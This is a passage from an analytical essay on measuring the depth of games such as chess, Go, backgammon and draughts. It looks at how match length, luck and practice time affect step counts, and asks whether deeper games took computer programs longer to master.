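where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick the k games she wins. A lead of 70 Elo points is therefore enough for a 75% step when the contest is a match. In single games a 75% step takes 191 points, so the same players form about 2.7 times as many steps in matches.

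Deca-chess works the same way, except that ten games can end 5–5. If a tie counts as half a win, Anna scores 73%. The 2,200 points between Regan's beginner and Kasparov then divide into about 29 steps at 75%, instead of 11.5.

The count has no upper limit because it grows with the length of the match. For long matches between players of similar strength, a match of n games multiplies the number of steps by roughly √(2n/π), so quadrupling the number of games doubles the count. A 101-game match would give chess more than 90 steps.

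Match length matters most for games like poker, which have no natural match. In the small online tournaments covered earlier, the weakest and strongest regular players were 1.2 steps apart, compared with 8.5 in chess. If a best-of-75 series of tournaments counted as one match, poker would have about as many steps as chess, and with a best-of-301 series it would have twice as many.

*How often does the best team win* (Lopez, Matthews and Baumer, 2017) used betting odds to estimate the strength of North American professional teams. When two randomly chosen teams meet on neutral ground, the better one typically wins 67% of the time in basketball, 64% in American football, 57% in ice hockey and 56% in baseball. If one step is a gap in strength that gives the better team a 75% chance of winning, the estimated range from the weakest team to the strongest in any season is 3.7 steps in basketball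 but only 0.9 in baseball.

A baseball team that wins 56% of single games wins 67% of best-of-13 series, which is how often the better team wins a single basketball game. Lopez and colleagues simulated the playoffs and found that baseball would need series of about 75 games to favour the best teams as strongly as basketball does. A basketball game contains many scoring attempts, and this length is probably part of the reason the better team wins more often in basketball than in baseball.

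Regan considers the problem irrelevant to most board games, but board games also differ in length. He notes that shogi and Go games typically last longer than chess games, which gives a small advantage more time to affect the result. A best-of-three match has about 1.5 times as many skill levels as a single game, a difference as large as Go's lead over chess in the rating lists. The moves of one Go game aren't separate contests, so this comparison doesn't show that length accounts for Go's lead, but it does show how large the effect of length could be.

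### Added luck

In coin-chess, each player wins a third of the contests by chance. A player who would score E in chess therefore scores

1/3 + E/3.

Someone who won every chess game would score only 67% at coin-chess, so coin-chess has no steps at a 75% threshold. At a 60% threshold, the stronger player has to score 80% in the chess games, which takes a lead of 241 points instead of the 70 needed in ordinary chess. The range of 2,200 points then holds about 9 steps instead of 31.

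*The New Chess World Champion* describes a version with an ordinary coin, in which chance decides half the contests, much as in 50%-chess. A player whose expected score is E without the coin now scores 1/4 + E/2, so nobody can exceed 75%. Regan says this reduces any game to a depth of 1, and strictly even that one step requires a champion who never draws or loses a contest decided by skill.

The table gives the number of steps in 2,200 points under each set of rules, assuming the Elo formula and no draws.

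| Threshold | Chess | 11-game match | Regan's coin | Coin-chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 63.1 | 171 | 31.2 | 20.5 |
| 60% | 31.2 | 84.7 | 14.9 | 9.1 |
| 65% | 20.5 | 55.7 | 9.1 | 4.3 |
| 75% | 11.5 | 31.8 | At most 1 | 0 |

The 11-game match multiplies the count by about 2.7 at every threshold, which is equivalent to changing the units. Luck reduces the count more at higher thresholds. Coin-chess has about a third as many steps as chess at 55%, a fifth at 65% and none at 75%. The choice of threshold hardly affects which of two games without luck has more steps, but it can decide the comparison between a game of skill and a game of chance.

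### Players who signal, and contests of height

The choice of players can change the count even more. Cauwet and colleagues describe a ladder for Go whose players don't try to play well. Each player has a number and encodes it in the first few stones, Black at the top of the board and White at the bottom. Whoever has the larger number then resigns. If the players can exchange b bits, there can be 2^b of them, each almost certain to beat the next. Ten bits allow 1,024 players and 1,023 steps.

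Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues proved in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that if each player can send n bits before the game is decided, any pattern of wins and losses among 2^n players is possible. The pattern could be a ladder, in which each player beats everyone below, or a circle, in which each player beats the next. Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 players, so it has a ladder of 46 steps even though its depth among people is about 1. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so its ladder would have more than 10^300 steps.

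Testing whether the players form a consistent order would not rule out these ladders, because their order is perfect. Cauwet and colleagues conclude that depth makes no sense without some limit on who may play. The obvious limit is to count only people who are trying to win. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that the signalling players aim neither to win nor to lose, so people are unlikely to play like them.

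That limit does not exclude contests such as who is taller, who was born first or who has the longest right foot, because everyone in them is human, would like to win and gets a reliable result. Suppose that the heights in a large group run from 140 to 200 cm, and that each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 cm. A difference of about 0.95 cm gives the taller person a 75% chance of winning, so the group forms about 63 steps. A ruler ten times as accurate gives about 630 steps, and with a perfect ruler every difference in height is a step. Greater accuracy has the same effect on the count as a longer match.

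A reader of Regan's post suggested an even emptier game, in which two players compare their ratings at that game and the higher-rated player wins. A coin toss breaks ties. Ratings could rise without limit as more people joined, even though the game involves no skill.

Starting the count from a newcomer instead of the worst performer doesn't help either. A newcomer of average height would still be many levels below the tallest person, and practice wouldn't close the gap. The levels between beginner and champion are interesting because people can move up through them, but the definition counts them even when people can't.

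### Equal playing time

The correction most often suggested for match length is to give every game the same playing time, as Robertie did. A participant in the forum discussion proposed a variant, the Elo range per unit of time. A player who is 100 points ahead wins 64% of single games and about 70% of best-of-three matches, which is equivalent to a lead of 151 points (the participant put it at 160). Tripling the playing time increases the lead by only half, so dividing by time would make longer matches look shallower. The participant therefore wanted to work out how the lead grows with time and correct for that.

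Both versions work for deca-chess, but the post's author replied that the time correction probably doesn't work for coin-chess, and a calculation supports this. Only one round in three involves a game of chess, so three rounds take about as long as one ordinary game. A player who never loses at chess wins 67% of single rounds and 74% of best-of-three matches. Coin-chess therefore still has no steps at a 75% threshold, and at 60% it has about 15 instead of 31.

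Equal time also leaves open how fast people should play. At three minutes per player, 45 games of chess fit into four and a half hours. If the range of ratings were as wide as in slow chess, fast chess would have about 63 steps at 75%, more than five times as many as slow chess. Extra time makes the problem with the height contest worse, because averaging repeated measurements reveals smaller differences between people.

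### A different percentage for each game

Another reader of Regan's post thought that winning 51% of backgammon games already shows superiority, and asked whether each game could have its own threshold. This works for coin-chess. A player who scores 75% in chess scores 58.3% in coin-chess, so a threshold of 58.3% restores all 11.5 steps.

The threshold percentage is hard to choose when the rules don't state how much luck the game involves. The reader suggested basing it on how widely players' results vary. But results are also closely bunched in a game with little to learn, so such a game would get a low threshold and could look as deep as chess.

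Jerdee and Newman fitted a luck parameter to game records, which makes the same correction as the 58.3% threshold. They warn that measures that ignore luck may be significantly wrong. But in backgammon the dice affect which decisions the players face, so there is no fixed share of luck to remove.

Calculating luck from the rules doesn't solve the problem either. *Quantifying Skill and Chance* defines skill, K, as how much more a player gains by responding perfectly to random moves than by also moving at random. Luck, L, is the difference between the best and worst chance events when both sides move at random. The index (K − L)/(K + L) runs from −1 for pure luck to +1 for pure skill. Backgammon scores 0, while chess, Go, draughts and noughts and crosses all score +1. Any game that involves skill but no chance events must score +1, so the index can't distinguish a deep game from a trivial one.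 The underlying numbers may also be unreliable. For noughts and crosses, the paper subtracts 0.5 from 0.59, gives the answer as about 0.5, and prints 1.00 in its results table.

### Counting only who wins more than half

In the method preferred in the forum post, a player's rank depends only on whether Alice beats Bob more than half the time, not on her exact winning percentage. Players then rank in the same order in chess, deca-chess and coin-chess, because neither a longer match nor a fair coin changes who is the favourite.

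Unfortunately, the count then also ignores how much stronger one player is than the next. Czarnecki and colleagues note that a game without cycles or ties has as many layers as it has strategies. A thousand players of different strengths would form 999 steps in either chess or draughts. Noughts and crosses would still differ because everyone who has mastered it draws, but a player who makes a mistake once in 1,000 games would be a full step below one who makes a mistake once in 2,000.

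Tiny differences in skill also take many games to detect. A player who wins 51% of games needs about 10,000 of them to be two standard errors above 50%, and one who wins 50.1% needs about a million. *How to Choose a Champion* similarly finds that, in a league where the weaker team sometimes wins, the number of games each team must play before the best one can be expected to finish first grows as the square of the number of teams. A league with ten times as many teams would therefore need a season about a hundred times as long.

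Cycles, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, are a further problem because bare majorities are enough to create them. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found cycles of three players in all three sets of records it examined of human games from two online chess servers. Some of these cycles may come from having too few games, since the strong online players covered earlier formed a clean order when they had met often enough. Counting every majority as a step still gives the most weight to the least reliable results.

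### Measuring steps by effort

The forum post mainly proposes replacing the percentage with a different unit. Each player would enter a tournament of long matches, playing half-heartedly in some and as well as possible in others. The difference between these two levels of play is one unit, and depth is the number of units between the worst and best players. The author admits that the tournament is unrealistic.

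Suppose that playing half-heartedly lowers everyone's performance by 100 Elo points. If that drop is the unit, the 2,200-point range in chess is 22 units. Playing 11-game matches stretches the range and the unit by the same factor, so the count is still 22. Luck shrinks both, again by the same factor, provided that the calculation adds up small gaps instead of comparing a beginner with the world champion directly. No other proposal here handles both match length and luck without an estimate of how much luck there is.

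A participant replied that the deepest games would then be those in which people differ greatly but can hardly change their own results. In a contest of height, for example, trying harder makes almost no difference, so the unit is close to zero and the depth is enormous. Another example was a contest over who has spent the most money on Pokémon cards. The same problem could distort the measurement of real games. Effort on the day might make little difference in a game that relies on trained reflexes, and the game could look deep for that reason alone. The author suggested also measuring how people improve over time, with and without effort, but saw no clean way to do it. He doubted that the height problem could be fixed while depth still meant the number of distinguishable levels.

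A second proposal in the discussion measures how ratings rise with computation and counts the Elo levels gained before more computation stops helping. A contest of height would score zero, because thinking longer doesn't make a competitor taller. The author thought the proposal sensible and possibly usable for people as well as programs, but objected that it still infers the gaps between levels from winning percentages, so coin-chess would again look shallower than chess.

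Counting skill levels until more effort stops improving play also requires a cut-off. Regan reports that doubling a chess program's speed was thought to add 50 Elo points in about 2004 and closer to 30 by 2014. A cut-off of 40 points per doubling would have ended the count between those years, while a cut-off of 10 would have let it continue.

### What each repair makes comparable

The table applies each proposal to three kinds of comparison, assuming that the same or similarly chosen people play both games.

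| Proposal | Two board sizes of one game | Two games without luck | A game of skill and a game of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal time, or Elo per unit of time | Yes | Yes, for stated time limits | No |
| A percentage for each game | Not needed | Not needed | Only if the share of luck is known |
| More than half | No | No | No |
| Half-hearted against best effort | In principle | If effort matters similarly in both | In principle, with the same condition |
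| Until effort stops paying | Yes, for a stated program and cut-off | Only if the program suits both games equally | No |

Depth is easiest to compare between two board sizes of the same game, which Cauwet and colleagues cite as an advantage of the measure, but playing time can change the size of the difference. In NoGo, the same seven programs covered a 41% wider range on the 6×6 board than on the 5×5 board. If playing time grows with the number of squares, 1.44 times as many games fit into the same period on the small board. Over a long match, this multiplies the small board's steps by 1.2 and reduces the larger board's lead to about 18%.

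Comparing chess and Go at equal time removes one objection to the count, but the count still depends on the choice of beginner, threshold and pace of play. Once these are fixed, it is meaningful to say that one game has more steps than the other, though we can be more confident about which has more than about the ratio between them.

Chess and backgammon are harder to compare because the number of steps in backgammon depends largely on how many games make up a match, and choosing that number by playing time is only a convention. The effort unit would avoid this problem, but nobody in the discussion had measured it for any game. Until someone does, comparing figures such as 8 steps for backgammon and 14 for chess means comparing a long backgammon match with a single game of chess.

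## What one step costs a human learner

Every step represents the same chance of winning, but some steps may take far more work than others. Mérő tried to relate steps to learning by estimating how many patterns a player knows. By a pattern he meant anything a player recognises as one unit, such as a typical arrangement of pieces around a king or the plan behind an opening. He concluded that players know between zero and tens of thousands of patterns in both chess and Go. Since Go had about twice as many steps by his count, a Go player would need fewer new patterns for each step.

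Mérő then compared a player who knows 2,000 patterns with one who knows 1,000. The first should beat the second more reliably in Go than in chess, which he thought was possible only if Go patterns are much more complex than chess patterns, at least below grandmaster level.

### Do more steps mean more complex patterns?

Suppose that learners of both games go from 100 patterns to 50,000, which is nearly nine doublings, and that every doubling is worth the same number of steps. With 7 steps in chess and 14 in Go, a player who knows twice as many patterns as the opponent would score 70% in chess and 85% in Go. With the counts from the rating lists, 11.9 and 16.8, the scores would be 81% and 89%, which reduces the difference from 15 percentage points to 8. This difference is an average over the whole range, and Go's extra steps could all lie among beginners or among experts.

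Go patterns may well be more complex than chess patterns, but even a large difference in the number of steps would not be evidence of that. A best-of-three match of Go has more steps than a single game, although the patterns are the same. A longer game may also add steps, and a participant in *Playing other abstract board games?* estimated that a game of Go lasts about 100 moves longer than a game of chess.

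### Where the pattern counts come from

Mérő relied on memory experiments associated with the economist Herbert Simon. Players looked briefly at a chess position, then at a meaningless figure that erased the visual after-image, and then set up the position from memory. Grandmasters made no mistakes with positions of 20 to 25 pieces from master games. When the researchers used dice to place the pieces, grandmasters did no better than weak players, so their advantage came from knowing chess rather than from better general memory.

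To turn this into a count, Mérő assumed that short-term memory holds at most seven patterns. A grandmaster who can reconstruct any position from master play must then have a different set of seven for each one. If the grandmaster knows N patterns and M positions can arise,

C(N, 7) ≥ M,

where C(N, 7) is the number of ways to choose seven patterns out of N. The positions came from 40 to 50 single moves into a game, and masters see about 1.8 to 2 sensible moves at each turn, so M is at most about 2^50.

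Mérő reported that this gives at least a few thousand patterns, but his own figures give only about 480, which is enough to form 2^50 (about 1.1 quadrillion) sets of seven. He raised his estimate nearly tenfold because some patterns are more common than others, and settled on 50,000 to 100,000.

Mérő also cited MAPP, a program that reconstructed positions from a stored list of piece groups. With about 1,000 groups it did as well as second-class amateurs, and its results suggested that it would need about 360,000 to match grandmasters. Mérő thought people need fewer because their patterns are richer than groups of pieces. That is plausible, but the estimates still range from 480 to 360,000.

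The figure for Go has even less support. Even the best Go players can't reconstruct a complicated position perfectly, so the calculation needs further assumptions. Mérő gave only the result, which was similar to that for chess. He found some support in other fields, such as the roughly 50,000 insects that a leading entomologist can tell apart, but admitted that such coincidences might be number mysticism. "Some tens of thousands" could also mean 20,000 patterns in one game and 80,000 in the other, which would be a bigger difference than the one in steps that he wanted to explain.

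Later research supports the importance of patterns more strongly than it supports any particular count of them. Gobet and Campitelli (2007), in *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, compared players' ordinary ratings with their ratings in speed chess, where each player has only five minutes and little time to calculate. The correlation was 0.83, as one would expect if both kinds of chess depend heavily on recognising familiar positions, but it does not show how many patterns a master knows.

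### Hours of practice to chess master

Hours of practice are easier to count than patterns. Gobet and Campitelli surveyed 104 Argentinian chess players, from amateurs rated 1490 to grandmasters. The players recalled how many hours a week they had spent on chess in each year of their lives, alone and with others, including tournament games.

Old rating lists showed when 34 players had reached 2200, the usual threshold for master level. By then they had practised for an average of 11,053 hours. The quickest had needed 3,016 hours and the slowest 23,608, almost eight times as many. A later review, *Deliberate practice*, also puts the minimum for master level at about 3,000 hours.

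The 11,000-hour average covers only players who became masters. Others in the sample had practised for more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters, so the average is not a good estimate of what a typical learner would need. Players' memories of practice from years ago are also inexact, although Gobet and Campitelli doubt that errors alone could produce an eightfold range.

Part of the range seems to depend on when people start. About one in four of those who began playing seriously by age 12 became an international master or grandmaster, compared with one in 55 of those who began later. Earlier starters also had higher ratings after the same amount of practice. Players who had ever had a coach were rated 168 points, or nearly one step, higher than others who had practiced with other people for the same amount of time. Coaching may not have caused all of this difference, since promising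 players are more likely to get a coach.

### Hours per step near the bottom and the top

The next table estimates how many hours a 75% step takes at three levels of chess. The first two rows use a 1973 estimate by Simon and William Chase, cited by Gobet and Campitelli, that a class A player has spent 1,000 to 5,000 hours on the game. Class A starts at a rating of 1800. The second row subtracts those hours from 11,053, the average number of hours to reach 2200. The third compares the 13 FIDE masters in the Argentinian sample with the 10 international masters, who rank one title higher.

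| Part of the chess scale | Steps at 75% | Hours of practice | Hours per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 to 1800 | 6.3 | 1,000–5,000 | 160–800 |
| 1800 to 2200 | 2.1 | 6,100–10,100 | 2,900–4,800 |
| 2165 to 2300 | 0.7 | 8,300 | 11,700 |

A step near master level therefore takes several times, and probably more than ten times, as much practice as a step lower down. The last row is very rough because the difference of 8,300 hours has a standard error of about 5,800 hours or more and includes practice that players did after reaching their level. None of the three grandmasters answered the questions about practice, so there is no figure for the last three steps up to Carlsen.

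The first steps may take less time than the table suggests. A participant in *Playing other abstract board games?* thought the first 1,000 Elo points, or about five steps, take only "a week or two", which is surely too optimistic for many people. *New study reveals how to best improve on Chess.com*, the website's own account of research by four Stanford students, covers 96,000 established users between March and October 2024. Structured lessons worked best for those rated below 500, with gains of up to 53 points, little more than a quarter of a step, but established users who are still rated that low are unlikely to be quick learners.

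Each step takes more practice than the last, which fits the usual learning curve. ChessBase's *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development* describes this curve as fast early improvement that slows and then levels off. It is less clear how much more practice each step takes. In the Argentinian sample, players one step higher had, on average, about 1.6 times as many hours of practice with others. But the line that Gobet and Campitelli fitted to predict rating rises only 243 points when this practice increases tenfold, so one more step would take about six times the hours. The two figures differ because practice predicts rating poorly. Many people practise for years and remain at a modest level, which flattens the line.

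Both figures conflict with Mérő's account of how experts develop, in which the number of patterns a player knows doubles at regular intervals on the way to mastery. If each doubling raised the player by the same number of steps, every step would take equally long. Since later steps take much longer, either learning slows down or new patterns become less useful.

The practice time needed to climb one step also depends on the player's habits, not just on the game. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal* tracked 44,213 Chess.com players through the site's own records, so it did not rely on memory. The players spent more than 90% of their time playing games, but deliberate practice, meaning exercises designed to improve play, raised ratings much more efficiently. *How long does it take to get good*, a blog post based on five and a half years of data, found only a weak link between how many games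 people played per month and how fast they improved.

### Should the ranks from 30 to 20 kyu count?

Go players have argued about whether the levels that beginners pass quickly should count as depth. In *Playing other abstract board games?*, a critic objected to the ranks from 30 to 20 kyu on these grounds, and one reply was that chess players rise just as quickly from a rating of 300 to 1000. Another participant agreed that both games have a "blunder-range" at the bottom, and found the last 1,000 points far more impressive than the first.

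If quickly learned levels don't count, chess loses more steps than Go. The Go ranks from 30 to 20 kyu contain 1.7 steps, while chess ratings from 300 to 1000 contain 3.7. Leaving out both ranges reduces Go from 16.8 steps to 15.1 and chess from 13.5 to 9.8, so Go's lead grows from about a quarter to about a half.

The critic argued more broadly that the same effort raises a player's rank less and less. He suggested a simple model in which strength grows with hours of study and the result depends on the ratio of the two players' strengths. If that ratio gives the odds of winning, every 75% step triples the hours. Starting from a single hour, the 11.9 steps in chess would then take about 476,000 hours, or 54 years without sleep, and the 16.8 steps in Go would take about 100 million hours. The odds must therefore rise much faster than the hours do. The critic called the model oversimplified,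 and he was right that later steps take more effort, but this is true of both games, so it doesn't make Go's count less valid than chess's.

### Practice time in Go and chess

If Go's extra steps took as long to learn as steps in chess, Go professionals should need longer to train. For chess, Gobet and Campitelli cite Nikolai Krogius, who found that grandmasters who learned the game at about six and a half took 16.3 years to achieve their first grandmaster result. Those who learned at about thirteen and a half took only 11.7 years, perhaps because the early starters spent some of their years playing casually as children. The fastest players need much less time. Ruslan Ponomariov started at seven and had a rating of 2550 before he was 13, climbing about ten steps in less than six years.

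There seems to be no comparable survey for Go professionals. Mérő held that reaching the top in any field takes at least ten years of intensive study, which would make Go and chess equal in this respect. A participant in *Playing other abstract board games?* considered Go deeper than chess but thought the two were very close in how hard they are to master, and gave no figures. If the total hours are equal, a step in Go takes on average 70% to 80% as many hours as a step in chess, because Go has more steps.

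Equal totals would not prove that the games are equally deep. The critic of the lowest ranks argued that all serious games must be equally deep for people, because the best players devote their lives to them and still fall far short of perfect play. Another participant answered that this is like measuring a mountain by the weight of a hiker's backpack, since people can put a lifetime into a fairly shallow game. That answer seems right, and it counts against measuring depth by practice time instead of steps. A working life limits the hours in both games, and better training can change those hours even when the rules stay the same. Gobet and Campitelli note that chess players have recently reached high levels faster than before, possibly because of computer databases and more frequent tournaments.

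Practice time therefore neither supports nor contradicts the ranking by steps, which puts Go above chess. A better test would be to follow people who learn both games and record how many hours they need for each step, since they would bring the same talent and much the same study habits to both.

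## Whether games with more steps took machines longer

If a deeper game takes longer to learn, programmers should have needed more years to get from beginner to champion strength in Go than in chess. The inference rests on a simple formula:

crossing time = number of steps / steps gained per year.

The crossing time is the number of years between the first program at beginner strength and the first to beat the best human.

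### When the formula predicts anything

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, puts the crossing time in chess at 49 years. The period runs from 1957, when a program was rated about 800, the group's figure for a human beginner, to 2006, when a program's rating passed the highest human one. The range from 800 to Carlsen's peak of 2882 holds 10.9 steps at a 75% threshold, so programs gained 0.22 steps a year. At a 60% threshold it holds 29.6 steps, so they gained 0.60 a year. The crossing time is 49 years in both cases because changing the threshold multiplies the number of steps and the yearly rate by the same factor.

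The formula is true by definition for any crossing that is already over. It can predict a future crossing only if the rate is known in advance. The number of steps alone can predict which game will take longer only if programs gain steps equally fast in every game.

The number of steps in a game can't reliably predict how long machines take to get from beginner to world champion. Coin-chess, in which chance decides two contests out of three, has about 9 steps at 60% where chess has 31, so at the chess rate machines would take 14 years. But the first program to beat the champion at chess would also be the favourite at coin-chess, so both games would take 49 years. An 11-game chess match has 85 steps, which would take 133 years at the same rate, but the same program would also beat the champion at that at about the same time. Scaling time by the number of steps might still work for games with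 similar contests and no added luck, and chess and Go are the obvious pair to try.

### Mérő's stalled chess programs

In 1989 the best chess programs were about as strong as a candidate master, which Mérő put at 2100 to 2300 points. The best Go programs barely matched an average intermediate player. Mérő denied that programmers had put less effort into Go, and mentioned a reported prize of a million dollars for a program of professional strength. He thought Go was harder to program because it was deeper. He suggested that its patterns were closer to those of everyday thinking, which computers handled badly.

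He also plotted the ratings of chess programs against the logarithm of the number of positions they examined in three minutes. Until about 1979 the points lay roughly on a straight line, and anyone who extended it that year could reasonably have expected a program of champion strength by the mid-1980s. (Herbert Simon had predicted in 1958 that reaching that strength would take ten years.) The line then flattened. Computers kept getting faster and programmers kept working, but programs did not get past international master level. Mérő thought this was because players above candidate-master strength rely more and more on intuition, which step-by-step calculation can't replace.

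A 1984 match seemed to support him. The Scottish master David Levy, rated about 2400, beat the reigning computer champion, Cray Blitz, 4–0 by playing quietly and avoiding complications.

The stall ended within eight years of Mérő's book, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes Deep Blue as combining a search through possible moves with a complicated handwritten formula for judging positions. Mérő had thought that programs much like this had reached their limit.

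The yearly list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association doesn't show a lasting stall either. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the list begins in 1984 with a program rated 1631 on a 4 MHz processor. By 2006 the top rating was 2902, a gain of 58 points (0.30 steps) a year. Part of this gain came from small computers catching up with the large ones that Mérő had plotted.

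Mérő was right that Go would take machines longer than chess. But he gave no rate of progress, so his count of steps didn't show how much longer.

### Regan's 99 years

Regan did supply a rate. In December 2014, in *The New Chess World Champion*, he compared programs across games as if they stood on the same step everywhere at any given date. His 14 steps for shogi, at 200 points each above a beginner rated 600, come to 3400. The best chess program was then near 3300, and the best shogi players were "barely fending off" their programs, so the figures seemed to fit. His count for Go was 25, so at nine years a step the gap between shogi and Go would be

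(25 − 14) × 9 = 99 years.

The post doesn't derive the nine years, but its other figures give a number close to it. Regan assumed that computers double in speed every two years. He first put the gain per doubling at 50 Elo points and later at 30. The next table converts several such gains into years per step.

| Elo points per doubling | Elo points per year | Years per 200-point step | Gap of 11 steps, in years |
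|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 8 | 88 |
| 44.4 | 22.2 | 9 | 99 |
| 40 | 20 | 10 | 110 |
| 30 | 15 | 13.3 | 147 |

Nine years therefore corresponds to about 44 points per doubling, which is between his two estimates. He may also have rounded. He credited chess programs with gaining 450 points in the 18 years since Deep Blue's win, which is a little over two steps, and rounding to two gives nine years per step.

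Regan introduced the 99-year figure only to warn against relying on it. He wrote that the gains in chess had come from better algorithms as well as faster computers, and that some had come in jumps. His warning proved justified 15 months later, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. *Insightful AI facts* gives the score as 4–1.

Both numbers in the calculation were poor. It used 25 steps for Go, but the rating lists give about 17 from a complete novice. It also used nine years per step, or 22 points a year, which came from a period when chess programs were already stronger than any human. While programs were still crossing the range of human skill, they gained 42 points a year if the crossing ended in 2006, or 52 if it ended in 1997.

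The assumption that programs stand on the same step in every game causes a further problem. It implies that a program ready to beat the Go champion would be equivalent to a chess program rated 5600. A human rated 2800 could draw at most one game in five million against it. Regan thought the highest possible chess rating might be between 3500 and 4500, so under this assumption no program would ever have mastered Go.

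Evidence of a jump came the day after the post appeared, when a reader described a new neural network from Google and the University of Toronto that had learned to predict the moves of Go professionals. It beat the program GNU Go in 97% of games without looking ahead. That score corresponds to a lead of 3.2 steps, which would have taken 28 years at Regan's rate.

A simpler method had worked better. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated from the past results of Go programs and predicted that they would pass the best humans in four years, which was off by one year. He didn't need a step count, and he used the rate of progress in Go rather than in chess. He was also somewhat lucky, because progress slowed in the following years before it sped up again with AlphaGo.

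### When programs crossed the human range

Most of the dates needed for a wider comparison are disputed at one end or the other.

In draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) puts the start of the crossing at about 1956, when Arthur Samuel showed his program on television, and no later than 1961. The group infers the program's strength partly from a rise in IBM's share price. The footnotes contain better evidence for the earlier date, a statement by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer that the program could easily defeat novices.

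The end date for draughts is less clear. Chinook became champion in 1994 after six draws with Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer. It never beat Tinsley, who was far stronger than any other human player. The latest defensible date is 2007, when Schaeffer's team found a way for either side to guarantee a draw from the starting position.

For chess, the 1957 date comes from an unsourced graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Another unsourced graph puts a program above 1000 points in about 1950. The end date could be 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but AI Impacts objects that winning one match doesn't show a program is stronger overall. The group prefers 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish list and the highest human rating so far was Kasparov's 2851. A 51-point lead gives an expected score of only 57%, and Rybka's rating comes from a list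 of computers, not from games against Kasparov.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) could establish only that Go programs were better than human beginners by 1987. Early programs rarely played in tournaments, so nobody rated them. Albert Zobrist wrote the first one in 1968, but its strength is unknown, so programs reached beginner level sometime between 1968 and 1987.

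Grace dates the end of the crossing to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. The match alone didn't settle who was stronger, but a version from that October won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten him. If the older version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the newer one should win more than half. This calculation multiplies odds along a chain of players, as the step count does. The score amounts to a gain of 1.9 steps in five months.

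AI Impacts' *Range of human performance*, which indexes the group's timings, lists neither backgammon nor shogi. Regan's remark shows that the best humans were still ahead of machines at shogi at the end of 2014. The table includes backgammon and shogi but leaves their undated entries blank. One of the two step counts for Go starts from 20 kyu and the other from 30 kyu.

| Game | First program at beginner strength | First to match or beat the best human | Crossing time (years) | Steps at 75% | Steps per year |
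|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 1956–1961 | 1994–2007 | 33–51 | 8–10 | 0.16–0.30 |
| Backgammon | – | – | – | 8–10 | – |
| Chess | 1957 | 1997–2006 | 40–49 | 10.9 | 0.22–0.27 |
| Shogi | – | After 2014 | – | 14 | – |
| Go | 1968–1987 | 2016–2017 | 29–49 | 15.1–16.8 | 0.31–0.58 |

Only the counts for chess and Go come from ratings. The others are estimates and recollections.

### Did the deeper games take longer?

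Go is the deepest of the three games with a crossing time, but it did not clearly take machines the longest. The crossing in Go lasted at most 49 years, because no Go program existed before 1968. AI Impacts also gives 49 years for chess. Go took longer than chess only if the chess crossing ended with Deep Blue and Go programs reached beginner strength before about 1977.

The formula predicted that Go would take machines much longer than chess. At the rate of progress in chess, machines would have needed between 55 and 75 years to climb Go's 15.1 to 16.8 steps. Even if the first Go program already played like a beginner, the earliest predicted date for reaching champion level is 2023, seven years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

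Draws could explain part of the prediction's error. Leaving them out adds about two steps to the chess count, which raises the rate and lowers the shortest prediction for Go to about 46 years. Go could have taken that long, but only if we use the earliest start for Go and the earliest end for chess.

Draughts fits the formula better. At the chess rate, its 8 to 10 steps would have taken 29 to 45 years, and they actually took 33 to 51. But these ranges are so wide that draughts also fits the claim that every game takes about 40 years, whatever its depth.

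The dates on which programs caught up with the champions follow the number of steps more closely than the crossing times do. Draughts came first, then chess, with shogi and Go years later. This fits Regan's assumption that programs improve at all games together. Go has about 4.9 more steps than chess when both counts start from a novice. If programs had kept improving after Deep Blue at their earlier average rate, they would have gained those steps by 2015, one year before AlphaGo's win. But the same calculation gives 2028 if the chess crossing ended in 2006, so the accurate estimate depends on choosing the end date after the result is known.

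Mérő's description of 1989 programs also contradicts the assumption. A chess program rated 2200 was 8.4 steps above a beginner rated 600. If an average intermediate Go player is between 10 and 5 kyu, Go programs were only four to six steps above a beginner. They then gained the remaining 11 to 13 steps in under three decades, at 0.4 to 0.5 steps a year, roughly twice the average rate in chess.

The step counts also don't explain how much longer machines took to master some games than others. Regan's figures give Go 11 more steps than shogi, but programs mastered shogi less than two and a half years before AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, if they mastered it first.

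### What else differed between the games

Three games are too few for a firm conclusion in either direction. Even if depth had no effect, the order of three crossing times would match the order of the step counts one time in six. With dates for all five games, a perfect match would be much stronger evidence, since it would happen by chance only one time in 120.

Research effort probably varied a lot between games. Computer scientists have studied chess so heavily that they call it the fruit fly of artificial intelligence, and the first complete chess program appeared 11 years before the first Go program, which Zobrist wrote for a thesis. Mérő's claim that Go received as much effort covers only the years before 1989. A fairer rate would divide the steps by years of programmers' work, but nobody seems to have added those up for any of these games.

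If computer speed doubles on a steady schedule, measuring the time machines took in doublings instead of years leaves the games in the same order. Hardware could change the order if the programs for one game ran on much larger machines, or if extra speed helped more in one game than another.

Faster hardware also accounts for only part of the progress. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared old and new versions of Stockfish and attributed 189 Elo points, almost one step, to hardware, out of a total gain of either 379 or 631. Better algorithms would then account for 50% to 70% of the gain. The tests used fast games, and the result may not hold for slow ones.

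New methods caused the largest errors in the forecasts, because the rate of improvement before a new method arrives is a poor guide to the rate afterwards. An expert quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016), before AlphaGo had played Lee Sedol, called it the first clear hybrid of deep learning and search and considered it a more significant advance in AI than Deep Blue. Such a method can also spread quickly between games. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned by playing against itself and overtook the strongest chess programs that used handwritten evaluations.

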